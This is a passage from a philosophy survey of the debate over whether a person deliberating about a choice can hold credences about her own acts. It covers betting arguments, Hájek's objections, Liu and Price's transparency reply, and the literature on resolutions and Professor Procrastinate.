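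He gives no calculation, but one can defend him by looking at the price at which Ruth would sell the bet. Suppose that A is worth 10 and B 6, and that a bet on A pays 2. Ruth would buy it for up to 2. She would want at least 2 to sell it, because she would still do A and have to pay out. So her betting rate is 1. If A and C are both worth 10, she would again buy the bet for up to 2, but she would sell it for any sum, since she could keep the money and do C. She has no single price for the bet, so she has no betting rate for A, and the incoherence disappears.

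The calculation also shows a limit of Levi's argument. If the bet on A pays 5, which is more than the 4 units by which Ruth prefers A to B, she would pay up to 5 for it but would sell it for anything over 4 and do B. So her betting rate is 1 only for bets too small to change what she does. Spohn's argument requires bets large enough to change it. With smaller ones, Ruth would refuse every bet on the worse act, and her betting rate for it would stay at 0. Spohn himself wrote in 1977 that credences are revealed in bets with "small stakes".

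### Agreeing to a bet without knowing which side

Rabinowicz didn't want to give up every connection between act-credences and bets. Ordinary bets fail to measure Ruth's act-credence because they give her a motive. If she has bought a bet on taking the job, she has a reason to take it, and if she has sold one, she has a reason not to. He therefore proposed what he calls a betting commitment. Ruth agrees to a price and a payout, and the other party then decides whether she is the buyer or the seller. As long as she has no idea which she will be, the commitment gives her no new reason to accept the job or to decline it. (For this to work, she must presumably find out only after she has acted.)

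Let the bet cost C and pay S if she does A, and let P(A) be her act-credence. The two sides of the bet have these expected utilities:

Buying: P(A) × S − C

Selling: C − P(A) × S

The value of buying the bet is the negative of the value of selling it. If Ruth's credence that she will accept the job is 0.7 and the payout is 100, buying and selling are both worth 0 at a price of 70. At a price of 60, buying is worth 10 and selling is worth −10.

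Having no idea which side she will get is different from thinking the two sides equally likely. If she thought them equally likely, the two figures would cancel at every price, and her answer would reveal nothing. Rabinowicz instead supposes that she takes every probability q of being the buyer equally seriously, from 0 to 1. For each q, the commitment is worth:

q × [P(A) × S − C] + (1 − q) × [C − P(A) × S]

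To say what she should do, he borrows a rule that Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed in 1982. It tells her to find the lowest expected utility that each option could have, given the probabilities she takes seriously, and to choose the option whose lowest figure is highest. As q goes from 0 to 1, the value of the commitment moves from the selling figure to the buying figure, so its lowest value is the lower of the two. Refusing is always worth 0. She should therefore accept only if neither figure is negative:

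P(A) × S − C ≥ 0 and C − P(A) × S ≥ 0

Both hold only if P(A) × S = C, that is, if P(A) = C/S. Ruth would accept the commitment only at a price of 70, which reveals that her credence is 0.7.

The result depends on the decision rule. Rabinowicz notes that she would refuse if she followed Levi's own rule for such cases. Under that rule, she first keeps every option that is best under at least one of the probabilities she takes seriously, then chooses the one whose worst outcome is least bad. At a price of 70, committing and refusing are tied, so both pass the first step. If she commits, she could lose 70 by buying the bet and declining the job, or 30 by selling it and accepting. If she refuses, she loses nothing, so she refuses. At other prices, both options still pass the first step, because committing is best if she is likely enough to get the better side of the bet, and refusing is best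 if she is likely enough to get the worse one. She would therefore refuse at those prices too. Someone who followed Levi's rule would never reveal an act-credence in this way, even if she had one.

The method also has practical difficulties. Rabinowicz admits that people normally have some inkling of which side they will get, which is enough to give them a motive again. Rabinowicz and Eriksson add that a bookmaker who offers such a deal may seem to know more than the bettor, who may then refuse it even at the price that matches her credence.

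Levi could also repeat his earlier objection. The calculation treats Ruth's answer to the job offer as an uncertain event and only the commitment as a choice. If she chooses both together, she can commit and accept the job. At a price of 70, she then gains 30 if she turns out to be the buyer and loses 30 if she turns out to be the seller. The only price at which she can't lose is 100, which makes her betting rate 1, as in Levi's original argument. So the method measures her act-credence only if she can settle the commitment while leaving the job undecided, and Levi would say that she isn't deliberating about the job in that case. This claim is more plausible for a choice she makes in a moment than for one that takes her until the end of next week.

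### Whether act-credences have any use

Ruth might have an act-credence that no bet could measure. Spohn also argued that such a credence would be useless to her, since she chooses the act she likes best however likely she thinks she is to choose it. Rabinowicz gives three answers to this argument.

Rabinowicz begins by asking why Ruth should give up a credence just because it is useless. She may have had good evidence for it before she started thinking about the job, and starting to deliberate gives her no evidence against it. A defender of the strong thesis has to show that keeping the credence would do harm. Levi claims that it would, because Ruth could no longer apply the principles of rational choice to herself. But this happens only if she uses the credence to calculate expected values.

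Rabinowicz also thinks that act-credences can save time. Suppose Ruth thinks of asking both employers for part-time work. If the idea doesn't appeal to her at first sight, and she thinks it very unlikely that she would choose it, she can reasonably give it less thought than her other options. It isn't clear how much the credence contributes here, because an option that looks unattractive deserves less thought anyway. The credence could also mislead her, because if she gives the option little thought, she may never discover that she was wrong about it.

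Finally, Rabinowicz argues that act-credences help explain why people waver, as in Death in Damascus.

Spohn replied privately that the answers about saving time and wavering treat decision theory as a theory of the process of deliberating, which is "something entirely different". He thought decision theory was entirely inadequate for that task, and that no adequate theory of the process existed. This is a fair defence of his 1977 claim, which was about the contents of a model of rational choice. But the strong thesis, as Rabinowicz words it, is about what agents believe. If Ruth uses an act-credence to decide how long to think about part-time work, she has one, even if a good model of her choice would leave it out. The reply also doesn't fully deal with Death in Damascus, where a causal decision theorist uses the act-credence to calculate which act is best, not just to describe how the man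 wavers.

The philosopher Howard Sobel suggested a more ordinary use. People mostly deliberate about what to do tomorrow or later, so it matters how likely they are to carry out what they decide. Rabinowicz replies that Spohn and Levi could agree, because they deny only that a person can predict her choice, not that she can predict whether she will carry it out.

### Belief and choice as separate parts of one mind

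If the strong thesis is true, Ruth's credence has to disappear when she starts to deliberate. On Monday she thinks it 70% likely that she will accept the job, and on Tuesday she begins to weigh up the offer. She still has her evidence and remembers how she arrived at the figure. According to Rabinowicz, Levi would say that she has to give up the belief to choose. Rabinowicz suggests that defenders of the thesis could avoid this by supposing that one part of the mind forms beliefs and another makes choices. The part that chooses needs some of the beliefs, such as how likely the job is to suit her, but has no access to the 70% estimate. Ruth would then keep her credence but be unable to use it in deciding.

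Sobel thought this might just be common sense in fashionable terminology. He wrote that when we are deliberating about what to do, we are not wondering what we will do. But if someone asks, we can start to wonder, and we find that we already have an opinion. He asked, "Did it suddenly materialize, in response to the question", and answered that no one would say so except to save an argument.

Sobel's remark supports the idea of separate parts, but it also weakens the strong thesis. If Ruth held the opinion before anyone asked, she had an act-credence while deliberating, and the defender can claim only that she had to keep it out of her deliberation. Rabinowicz asks why she would need to, if the credence does no damage there. Keeping it out would stop her from arguing "I am likely to accept, so I should", but as Joyce pointed out, she can avoid that argument without hiding the credence from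 herself.

### Levi's amendment and concession

Levi complained that Rabinowicz's version of the weak thesis was too strong. He began with a trivial exception. Ruth is certain that she will either accept or decline, so she assigns a probability of 1 to a prediction about her own choice, but she can still deliberate.

His more important change is to allow options with a probability of 0, which Rabinowicz's wording rules out. In Levi's version, Ruth must regard each of her options as a serious possibility, which means that it is consistent with everything she fully believes. An option can be a serious possibility and still have a probability of 0. Suppose she has to pick a point on a line, and thinks that she is equally likely to pick any of them. There are infinitely many points, so if each had the same positive probability, the total would exceed 1. Each must therefore have a probability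 of 0, though she will certainly pick one of them.

Even the amended thesis is open to question. Rabinowicz mentions Erik Carlson's point that a person may be sure she won't do something only because she is sure she won't consider it. Ruth, for example, may be certain for this reason alone that she won't apply for a job in Norway, while believing that she might well apply if she thought about it seriously. It would be odd to say that applying is therefore impossible for her. Levi could answer that the thesis covers only the options she is deliberating about. Once she starts to consider Norway, she loses her reason for being certain.

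Rabinowicz had described Spohn and Levi as trying to show that an agent can't have betting rates for her own options "on pain of contradiction or incoherence". Levi replied that neither had claimed this without further assumptions. In his view, an agent's credences about her own acts are useless to her while she deliberates, but not incoherent.

Levi also accepted that there are other kinds of degree of belief, which have nothing to do with expected values. He favoured one, based on the work of the economist G. L. S. Shackle, that a person uses to judge whether she believes a hypothesis strongly enough to accept it as true. His argument about bets doesn't obviously apply to degrees of belief of this kind.

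### Which arguments stand

By 2007, both sides agreed that ordinary bets can't measure a deliberating agent's act-credences. They disagreed about whether this was because the agent has no such credences or because bets are the wrong way to measure them. Rabinowicz and Eriksson describe a case without deliberation, in which a man is fairly confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If he bet on it, he might lie awake trying, so he wouldn't bet at the odds that match his confidence, even though he clearly has some. They quote Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher who in 1926 developed a theory of credences based on bets. Ramsey had noticed that offering a bet may change a person's opinion, much as introducing a charge to measure an electric field changes the field.

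The sleeper example is good evidence for Rabinowicz's view that credences and betting rates can differ. Joyce had reached a similar conclusion in 2002. His paper *Levi on causal decision theory* attributes Levi's result to a flawed model of how to measure belief. Liu and Price report that Joyce thought the argument about bets showed only that act-credences are hard to measure.

Liu and Price point out that the strong thesis holds within Ramsey's own theory. They compare a person's choices to a bank of switches, whose settings a theorist uses to work out what the person believes and wants. A bet on the position of one switch just adds a reward for setting it that way, so the theorist can't use the bet to learn what the person expects. Someone who thinks credences are only dispositions to bet can therefore keep the strong thesis, but would also have to say that the man who refuses to bet on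 falling asleep doesn't expect to fall asleep.

Without that definition of credence, neither Spohn's betting argument nor its repaired version supports the strong thesis. Levi's argument still gives Ruth a reason not to use her act-credences to price bets on her own options, at least when she chooses the bet and the act together. Spohn's point about usefulness also still holds for theories that need only the probabilities of results given acts, since those theories can leave out act-credences. But if Daniel interrupts Ruth and asks for her credence, neither point gives her a reason to deny that it is 70%. The weak thesis is left almost unchanged, since Rabinowicz called Levi's version of it controversial but granted it for the sake of argument.

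## 2016 to 2020: Hájek's case for self-prediction and the answer from Liu and Price

By 2007, the argument over the strong thesis was mostly about bets. In 2016 Hájek instead asked what else would follow if a rational person had no act-credences while deliberating. He renamed the thesis DARC, for "Deliberation Annihilates Reflexive Credences", and thought its consequences were bad enough to justify rejecting it. Liu and Price replied that the consequences are ordinary and harmless, and that the thesis, properly understood, is true.

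Hájek begins by arguing that someone who is deliberating is uncertain what she will do, and that probability is our best theory of uncertainty. He concludes that, unless there is a reason against it, she may assign probabilities to her options.

### Credences that vanish and return

In Hájek's main example, a diner will choose between red and white wine this evening. In the afternoon he idly puts the chance of red at one half. At seven he starts to think about which to order, and a few minutes later he orders. Defenders of the thesis allow him a credence in the afternoon and another once he has ordered, but none while he is deliberating.

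This conflicts with the standard Bayesian rule, which says that a person's new credence in any claim should be her old credence in that claim given what she has learned. The diner learns nothing that would make his credence in red disappear at seven. The rule can't restore it afterwards either, because there is no old credence to update.

It also conflicts with the Reflection Principle, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. According to this principle, a person's credence now should be the average of the credences she might have later, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. If the diner thinks he is equally likely to be at 0.8 or at 0.2 for red by seven, he should now be at:

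0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5

But if he expects to be deliberating at seven, and the thesis is true, he expects to have no credence then. So his current credence of one half cannot be an average of the credences he expects to have at seven.

Hájek also thinks people compare the likelihood of their options while deliberating. His diner judges that he is more likely to have red wine than to have red wine followed by port, and more likely to have both than to drink a shot of petrol. A defender of the claim that deliberation crowds out prediction could reply that the first comparison follows from logic alone, and that petrol was never a serious option. Hájek's example of a job offer is harder to dismiss. Someone is choosing between jobs at two universities when the dean of one adds $10,000 to the salary. She hasn't decided, but it seems natural for her to think she is now more likely to go there.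 An onlooker who heard about the raise would certainly think so.

### Gaps that spread

Suppose Hájek is deciding whether to go to Italy or Iraq on holiday, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. His credence that she will worry would have to equal his credence that he will go to Iraq, so the strong thesis rules out both. Spohn and Levi had already accepted this kind of result, so the example doesn't refute them.

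Some of Hájek's variations are more awkward for defenders of the thesis. Suppose he is choosing between pizza and Chinese food on a Tuesday, and believes that he will make the same choice next Tuesday. The thesis then implies that he can't have a credence about next week's dinner, although most defenders say that people can predict their later choices. If he believes that his twin will choose as he does, he can't have a credence about the twin's dinner either, although the thesis was not meant to cover other people's acts. Even a credence of 0.9 that he will go somewhere on holiday is a problem, since it implies that his credence in going to Italy is at most 0.9. A defender could reply that an upper limit is not a credence, but the pizza and twin examples still remove two of the exceptions that made the thesis look modest.

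### Learning that the person is you

Hájek next imagines someone who knows a great deal about a person's options, tastes and habits, but not who the person is. Suppose Daniel gives Ruth an anonymous description of a woman with a job offer, and Ruth thinks it 70% likely that the woman will accept. Ruth then realises that she is the woman described. It would be odd if this made her lose her credence, since everything she based it on is still true.

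In a harder version, she has descriptions of two people and knows only that she is one of them. If she has a credence about what each will do, one of those credences is about her own choice. If she thinks she is equally likely to be either person, she has no reason to drop one credence and keep the other, so she would have to drop both, including the one about a stranger. Even if she were 99.9% sure which person she was, she could be certain of complying with the thesis only by having no credence about either.

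People also seem to have better evidence about their own choices than onlookers do. Ruth and Daniel both know about the two offers she accepted, but Ruth may also notice a slight inclination to accept this one before anyone else could detect it. Price argued in 2012 that a deliberating agent's special authority over her own acts "trumps" any prediction of them. Hájek replies that, if so, the onlookers rather than the agent should give up their credences, because they lack her information.

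This assumes that people can tell what they are inclined to do. According to PhilArchive's *Citations of Deliberation welcomes prediction*, Yoaav Isaacs and Benjamin Levinstein (2023) hold that people are imperfectly reliable at identifying even their own credences, utilities and available acts. If they are right, Ruth's extra evidence is weaker than it seems. But weak evidence is a reason to hold a cautious credence, and she still has all the evidence Daniel used.

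### What act-credences could be for

Spohn had said that act-credences have no role in decision making. Hájek answers with a comparison from the philosopher Edward Elliott. In Savage's theory, how much a person wants rain plays no part in her choices either, because she can't affect the rain, but nobody concludes from this that people have no preferences about the weather.

Hájek also lists theories that do use act-credences, including causal decision theory, which needs them in cases such as Death in Damascus, and Skyrms's model of deliberation. Skyrms used his model to derive several of game theory's solutions from maximising expected utility, so that game theory and decision theory no longer needed separate accounts of rational choice. In a recorded talk in 2015, Hájek discussed what the thesis would mean for Pascal's Wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible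 reward is infinite.

The examples from game theory are less convincing. In a "trembling hand" equilibrium, each player allows for a small chance that any of them, including herself, will make a move by mistake. But she doesn't choose to slip, so slipping isn't one of her options, and a defender of the thesis can let her assign a probability to it given what she decides. Hájek also cites Aumann's correlated equilibrium, which Levi had objected to. *Towards a Unified Belief Structure in Games with indeterminate probabilities* (2013) sides with Levi and Spohn, and calls it "conceptually untenable" to treat probabilities for everyone's acts as a player's own prior beliefs.

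In another of Hájek's cases, the diner likes both wines equally and decides to toss a fair coin. Hájek says the diner is then rationally required to have a credence of one half that he will order red. *Towards a Unified Belief Structure* answers arguments of this kind by saying that the probability is really about the randomising device. This is a little too quick, because if the diner is sure he will obey the coin, his credence in heads is also his credence that he will order red. But once he has resolved to obey the coin, he has finished deliberating, so the example doesn't tell us much about the strong thesis.

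Hájek does better against Levi's argument that act-credences would leave the principles of rational choice with nothing to forbid. The argument requires Ruth to be certain that she will choose rationally, and few people have good enough evidence of their own rationality to be certain of that. Even if she were, she might not yet have worked out which option is rational, so for all she knew, she might choose either. Levi could stipulate that an ideally rational agent sees the answer immediately, but then she never deliberates, and the slogan should be "rationality crowds out deliberation".

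### Miss Marple and the butler

Liu and Price begin their reply with an example about Miss Marple. Until lunch, she was 75% confident that the butler did it. At lunch she found new evidence, and now she is pacing the garden, thinking about what it means. If PC Plod reports that she is 75% confident, he is misleading people, because that was her view before lunch. She will have a new view when she comes in for tea. Until then she has no current view, like a satnav that is recalculating a route.

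Liu and Price argue that anyone who takes time to revise her beliefs will have gaps of this kind, with all the consequences Hájek complained about. If Miss Marple knew before lunch that she would spend the afternoon reconsidering, she couldn't have followed the Reflection Principle, read literally. If she thinks a guilty butler would be likely to strike again, her credence that there will be another murder is suspended too. Suppose she then realises that the butler is a man she once saw trying on a bowler hat. She had implicitly thought it almost impossible that this man was the murderer, and now that credence is also under review. On this view, deliberation is a kind of updating, and its gaps are no more alarming than Miss Marple's.

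The comparison shows that a theory of belief for real people has to allow some gaps in their beliefs. It gives less support to the claim that Ruth has such a gap. Miss Marple is reconsidering because she found new evidence, but Ruth found none when she sat down to think about the job. Liu and Price accept this difference and rely on a further argument to explain it.

Miss Marple's gap in credence may also be less complete than it looks. Suppose PC Plod runs into the garden at three o'clock and asks whether to stop the butler, who is leaving with a suitcase. Although she doesn't plan to settle her opinion until tea, she would make a rough estimate and act on it. Ruth will be deliberating until the end of next week, and she will have many occasions to do the same. Liu and Price allow that a model of Miss Marple could keep the 75% on record, marked as under review. They think whether to call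 it her credence is then partly a matter of terminology.

They also consider whether people might be unable to forecast a choice while making it. They imagine a creature called Partial Dice Head, which tosses an internal coin to decide whether to go left or right. While the coin is in the air, it can have a credence of 50% that it will go left. Total Dice Head has no coin, so it unplugs its own processor and tosses that, and can't consider any evidence until the processor is back in place. If people are like Total Dice Head when they choose, the strong thesis is true of them because of how they are built. But people don't need to attend to a belief to have it. Ruth doesn't stop believing that Paris is in France while she thinks about the job, and Hájek says the same is true of credences.

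### Transparency and the toast

The further argument comes from the philosopher Richard Moran's account of self-knowledge. If someone asks Ruth whether Daniel believes it is raining, she thinks about Daniel. If someone asks whether she believes it is raining, she ordinarily looks out of the window. She answers a question about her own mind by answering one about the weather. Roy Edgley called this "transparency", because a person looks through the question about belief to what the belief is about.

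Moran explains it by distinguishing two ways of asking "What do I believe?" Someone who asks it as a theoretical question wants a true description of her state of mind, and may use any evidence about herself. Someone who asks it as a deliberative question wants to make up her mind, and so has to consider what is true. Moran argues that nobody could take only the theoretical approach to her own mind, because someone who only collected evidence about her beliefs would never form any beliefs for the evidence to be about.

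He applies the same distinction to action. When Ruth asks herself "What will I do?", she ordinarily considers the salary, the city and the work, and so the question becomes "What shall I do?" Once she has answered it, she knows what she is going to do and can tell Daniel. Liu and Price take the truth in Levi's slogan to be that Ruth can know what she will do by deciding, but can't also find it out from evidence about herself while she is deciding.

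This is how they answer the point about better evidence. Ruth has a source of knowledge that onlookers lack, because she can decide, but using it closes off the source that onlookers use. They think her credence lapses for the same reason when she recognises herself in the anonymous description, provided she is deliberating at the time. The answer works less well for the two descriptions. If Ruth doesn't know which of the two choices is hers, she can't replace either forecast with a decision, and it's hard to see why she should give either up.

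Liu and Price illustrate transparency with a guest at a bed and breakfast. On the first morning, the owner asks him whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order it tomorrow. If he says yes to the first question and doesn't eat the toast, she can still charge him for it. His answer to the second is only a forecast, so she can't bill him if it is wrong. After a week of wrong forecasts, she asks him sarcastically whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order it today.

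The second half of her new question is odd for several practical reasons. The guest may be unable to think about both halves at once. If he answers the first, he has nothing left to say about the second. And his expectation may keep changing while he makes up his mind. The deeper reason, on Moran's account, is that for someone who is deciding about toast, the second half only repeats the first.

Yet the guest could reply, "I expect so, I've never managed to refuse toast, but give me a minute." This reply makes sense, which it wouldn't if its two halves answered the same question. Liu and Price could answer that he briefly stopped deciding to make a forecast. Their view would then be close to the modest reading that Rabinowicz mentioned, on which a person can observe herself or decide, but not both at once.

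That reading doesn't amount to the strong thesis. Hájek compares it to the drawing that people can see as a duck or as a rabbit, but never as both at once. He points out that a person can have a credence without being aware of it, so having one isn't like seeing a picture in a certain way. Transparency is about how a person answers a question about herself, while the strong thesis is about which credences she has. Even for beliefs, looking outward is only the usual way to answer. If someone asks Ruth whether she believes there will be a war, she may remember telling Daniel so this morning and say yes, without thinking about the prospects of war.

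### How much of this is about words

Before the 2019 papers, Price had suggested that a deliberating agent may have act-credences, but that they are "muted" and don't guide her decision as credences normally would. The philosopher John Cusbert compared deliberation to a clutch that disengages these credences. Hájek replied that muted credences are still credences, and that Price's suggestion was therefore a retreat from the thesis.

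Suppose that Ruth can book a removal van today for 100, which she won't get back if she declines the job. If she waits until she has decided, the van will cost 300, but she will pay only if she accepts. With an act-credence of 0.7, the expected cost of waiting is:

0.7 × 300 = 210

So she should book today. If her credence were below one third, she should wait. Her 70% credence guides this decision as credences normally do, in a week when we would ordinarily say she is still deliberating about the job. If it is muted at all, that happens only when she considers whether the job is worth taking.

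Liu and Price can reply that while Ruth is thinking about the van, she isn't deliberating about the job. Levi answered Rabinowicz's objection about bets in much the same way. The disagreement depends on what "while she is deliberating" means. If it means the whole period until she answers the employer, she can have an act-credence and use it well. If it means only the minutes she spends weighing up the job, the thesis is easier to defend but rules out much less. In their other paper, Liu and Price distinguish the whole process of deciding from its separate steps, and warn that people who use "deliberation" for both may misunderstand one another.

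The dispute is therefore partly about words, as Liu and Price say. They and Hájek could agree on everything that goes through Ruth's mind that week and still disagree about whether to call the 70% a credence while she is weighing up the job. But they also disagree about whether rationality requires her to give up the 70%, and Hájek seems right that it doesn't. Transparency explains why the figure doesn't help her judge the job, but that isn't a reason for her to stop believing it.

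### The forecast in Ruth's pocket

Liu and Price deny that a digital assistant's forecast of what the guest will order is the guest's own, because the assistant isn't responsible for what he decides. They compare it to a tennis match in which a player has challenged a line call and everyone is waiting for a ruling from Hawk-Eye, the ball-tracking system. Someone's phone might predict the ruling, but the prediction wouldn't count as a ruling.

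A ruling, though, is more like a decision than a belief, and everyone agrees that there is no decision until the guest makes it. A weather app may be a better comparison for the assistant when asking whether he can have a credence. If the app gives a 60% chance of rain, that becomes his credence once he believes it, whether or not the phone is part of him. The question is then whether he may believe the forecast, and Hájek says that he should. In general, people should match their credences to those of a source they regard as an expert, and the strong thesis would rule this out whenever the expert's subject is their own choice.

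Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast of someone's choice may affect what it predicts, as MacKay pointed out. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* describes a machine that is 99% accurate about people who don't see its forecasts but fails with Bob, who sees them and, like Fred Schmidlap, does the opposite. So before Ruth adopts a forecast from her phone, she has to consider whether it accounts for her having read it. If it does, or if she is too stubborn for it to sway her, she can treat it as she would Daniel's.

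Bob could also predict his own choice without a machine. He would then either predict wrongly or fail to rebel against his prediction, so he would have trouble keeping an act-credence. But that is because he is contrary, unlike most people who deliberate.

*Physical grounds for causal perspectivalism* (2020) applies Liu and Price's question to a simple machine that acts at random and learns how its acts change what its sensors detect. An observer would give each of its possible acts the same probability. The paper says it would be hard to claim that the machine controls its acts, though the machine does control the internal model that responds to them. If so, the acts aren't options in the sense that matters here, and the machine is a poor test of the thesis.

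Groups are a better test of the thesis. Hájek points out that we often attribute beliefs and decisions to groups, which have no experience of switching between standpoints, and he finds the thesis especially implausible for them. Suppose a council is deciding whether to close a library, and its budget office, which has no vote, puts the chance of closure at 60%. Under Liu and Price's test of responsibility, the office is like the phone, and the council itself has no forecast. But if the councillors read the figure, believe it and use it to plan next year's staffing, the council does seem to have a forecast.

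### Since 2020

Later work has mostly moved on from whether act-credences exist to how people should use them. In *Self-Prediction in Practical Reasoning*, Stephen White (2021) examines several arguments against using predictions of one's own conduct in deliberation and concludes that they don't justify a complete ban. Imperfect people have to manage themselves, so they need to know how they are likely to go wrong. He adds that what a person would do if she were fully rational and strong-willed still matters, even when she predicts that she will do less. He mainly discusses future conduct, which most defenders of the strong thesis already allow people to predict.

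In her 2026 draft, Hieronymi starts with what she calls happy cases, in which people predict that they will do what they have strong reason to do. If Ruth can see that the new job is much better, she may expect to accept it for that reason. Her forecast and her decision rest on the same facts about the job, and it's hard to see how one could crowd out the other. Philosophers have written more about unhappy cases, such as Professor Procrastinate, who has good reason to write a book review but predicts that he won't. In 2016, Vavova had already objected in *Deliberation and prediction* that choosing a wine is too easy an example, and that the real difficulty appears when people resolve to do something they will probably fail to do.

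## 2013 to 2026: resolving and promising when you expect to fail

Vavova took her main example of a hard resolution from the philosopher Berislav Marušić. A man is thinking about running a marathon, which would mean months of training. He has kept about 30% of his past exercise resolutions, so he seems to have about a 30% chance of keeping this one. Can he rationally believe that he will run, and should he resolve to?

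If he believes he will run, he goes against his evidence. If he believes he probably won't, it's hard to see how he could sincerely resolve to run. He could avoid both problems by making no resolution, but Vavova points out that people in his position would then have to give up marriage vows and attempts to stop smoking.

Marušić told the interviewer Richard Marshall, in *evidence agency and bad faith*, that the runner can't consistently intend outright to run while believing that he probably won't, because people plan with their intentions and beliefs together. So Marušić thinks it doesn't help to suggest that the runner could intend to run without believing that he will, as the forgetful man intends to post his bills.

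### Reasons for running and evidence about the runner

Marušić's own answer, in *Promising against the Evidence* (2013), is that the runner may believe he will succeed. When it is up to someone whether to do something, his reasons for doing it partly determine whether he can rationally believe that he will. If running the marathon is worth the effort, the runner can decide to do it and believe that he will, although a bookmaker who knew his record would bet against him. If he consulted only his record, he would, in Marušić's words, "treat a practical question as a theoretical question", as though he had no say in whether he finished.

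Marušić wants the runner to use his record to judge how difficult the training will be, and so whether it's worth doing and how to prepare for it. He thinks the runner rationally believes that he will run, but that his record prevents him from knowing it. He compares the runner to someone who has done a long calculation correctly but doesn't know that her answer is right, because she often makes mistakes in such calculations.

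Vavova supports part of this answer by comparing the runner with a superb athlete who keeps all her resolutions but has only a 30% chance of winning a place in the race by lottery. A bookmaker would offer the same odds on both. But the runner can decide to keep training, whereas the athlete has no control over the lottery. If the runner bet against himself as he would bet against a lottery ticket, he would be "treating something that is up to us as if it isn't".

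She concludes that deliberation complicates prediction but doesn't rule it out. She tentatively suggests two ways the same 30% might mean different things to the two people. The runner might be entitled to a credence in success above 30%, because free agents aren't bound by statistics about their decisions the way they are by a lottery. Or he might treat his record as weaker evidence than the lottery odds, and so be less sure that 30% is the right figure.

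The higher credence is hard to justify. The runner's past resolutions were also up to him, and he broke 70% of them, so the 30% already reflects his freedom. Suppose 100 people with his record each raise their credence to 60% and pay a bookmaker 60 for a bet that returns 100 if they run. The bookmaker takes in 6,000 and pays out about 3,000, unless having the bets makes more of them run. Vavova's other suggestion is more plausible, since a handful of broken resolutions is weaker evidence than the known odds of a lottery. But being less sure of the figure gives the runner no reason to think the true one is higher.

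In their later paper, Marušić and Schwenkler describe a runner who faces both kinds of uncertainty about a race. He has an 80% chance of getting a place in the lottery and, if he gets one, an 80% chance of running, so a bookmaker would put the chance that he runs at 64%. The runner can decide to run if he gets a place, but he can't decide to run if he runs. Similarly, he can decide to run unless he injures his ankle, but not to run unless he feels like staying in bed. An injured ankle would give him a reason not to run but wanting to sleep in would not, so a plan that made an exception for sleeping in would hardly be a decision to run.

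Marušić and Schwenkler don't think decision theory can explain this difference. Suppose the runner compares training alone, joining a group at a gym, and joining the group and hiring a trainer as well. He weighs the costs against his chances and joins the group, which gives him an 80% chance of running. He has decided that he will run and concluded that there is a 20% chance he won't. They find this combination incoherent. It is incoherent only if deciding to run commits him to believing outright that he will, which many philosophers who separate intention from belief would deny.

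The runner also seems to need forecasts of his own behaviour to prepare well. Marušić and Schwenkler have him watch films such as *Chariots of Fire* in the week before the race, because otherwise he is likely to want to skip it. This is a prediction about what he will want, which is close to a prediction about what he will do. In *From Outside of Ethics* (2018), a review of Marušić's book, Vavova argues that considering how difficult an action is can't replace considering how likely one is to succeed. Moving a heavy dresser by herself would be difficult, but she has no doubt that she could do it, so she might reasonably not wait for help. A gambler who considered only how difficult it would be to quit could reason in the same way and decide to keep visiting his friends at the casino, relying on willpower. That plan is foolish because he will probably fail.

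Marušić accepts that people sometimes need to take an observer's view of themselves to choose such precautions. Vavova replies that if this view disrespects their agency, it does so even when it is useful. She also notes that good precautions change the evidence. If the gambler pays to have casinos ban him, and this makes him likely to quit, his belief that he will quit no longer goes against the evidence. This is a serious problem for Marušić, because the resolutions that seem most reasonable then don't need his theory.

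None of this directly tests the strong thesis. The runner can't run the marathon today. His present options are things like signing up and starting to train, so Spohn and Levi would let him have a credence of 0.3 about the race. Marušić's restriction, unlike theirs, covers later acts, but it limits only how the runner may settle what he will do. He may still use the same evidence for other purposes.

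### Professor Procrastinate

If people may predict their later acts, they can use the predictions to decide what to do now. The standard example is Professor Procrastinate, whom the philosopher Holly Goldman (now Holly Smith) introduced in 1978 and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made well known in 1986. In the version that Baker retells in *Knowing Yourself*, a colleague has written a good but obscure book, and the professor could write a review that brought out things other reviewers would miss. But if he agrees, he will keep putting it off and never finish. That would be the worst result, because the book would get no review at all. Should he agree?

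Philosophers called actualists say he should decline, because they judge each choice by what would actually happen if he made it. Possibilists say he should agree, because the best course of action open to him is to agree and then write the review. He is lazy but able to write it, and only his own choices will stop him.

A simple calculation shows how a forecast could matter. Suppose a finished review is worth 10, declining is worth 5, and agreeing without writing is worth 0. If p is the professor's credence that he would write the review after agreeing, then:

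Agree: 10p

Decline: 5

He should agree only if p is more than one half. If he thinks he has a 10% chance of finishing, agreeing is worth 1 and he should decline.

Both views have unattractive results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), the main objection to possibilism is that it can require a person to take the first step towards a disaster, however terrible, even when she is certain not to take the second step. Actualism can seem to excuse too much. Baker describes Sarah, who could save everyone in a power plant by holding down a lever with a spider on it. She is free to keep holding it despite her fear, but she would let go and run. If she presses an alarm instead, half the people will survive. It seems wrong that she can justify letting half her colleagues die by saying she would otherwise have chosen to let them all die.

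Possibilists can answer that the professor also has a conditional obligation. He ought to agree and write the review, but *given* that he won't write it, he ought to decline. A friend who knows him may also be right to advise him to decline. Fred Feldman, a possibilist, compares the friend to someone advising a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, nobody should tell him to turn right. With these additions, the two sides can agree about how to act on a reliable forecast that the professor won't write the review. They still disagree about whether he has done anything wrong by declining.

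Jackson and Pargetter thought that the professor ought to decline and also that he ought to agree and write the review. He can't do both, but they denied that this was a problem, because if he did agree and write it, it would no longer be true that he would fail after agreeing, and so he would no longer be obliged to decline. The blog post *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) points out that this works only if there is a definite fact about what he would do. If it was only overwhelmingly likely that he would fail, writing the review wouldn't change how likely failure was beforehand, so he still ought to have declined. The post concludes that he should simply decline, though it would be good if he wrongly agreed and then, against the odds, finished.

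This conclusion seems right for someone who has to answer the invitation with only an estimate of his own reliability. According to Vavova's review, even Marušić thinks it may be improper for the professor to promise a review unless he first does something to make the promise credible.

### Pierre's secret

White defends planning of this kind against Marušić's charge that it evades responsibility. Suppose you would like to call your mother on Mother's Day, but you know from experience that you will probably say something cruel. White thinks you may reasonably send an email instead. In doing so, you admit that you can't settle now what you will choose to say on the phone, because you would probably abandon any resolution to be kind. You can still accept that your words would be your own choice and your own fault.

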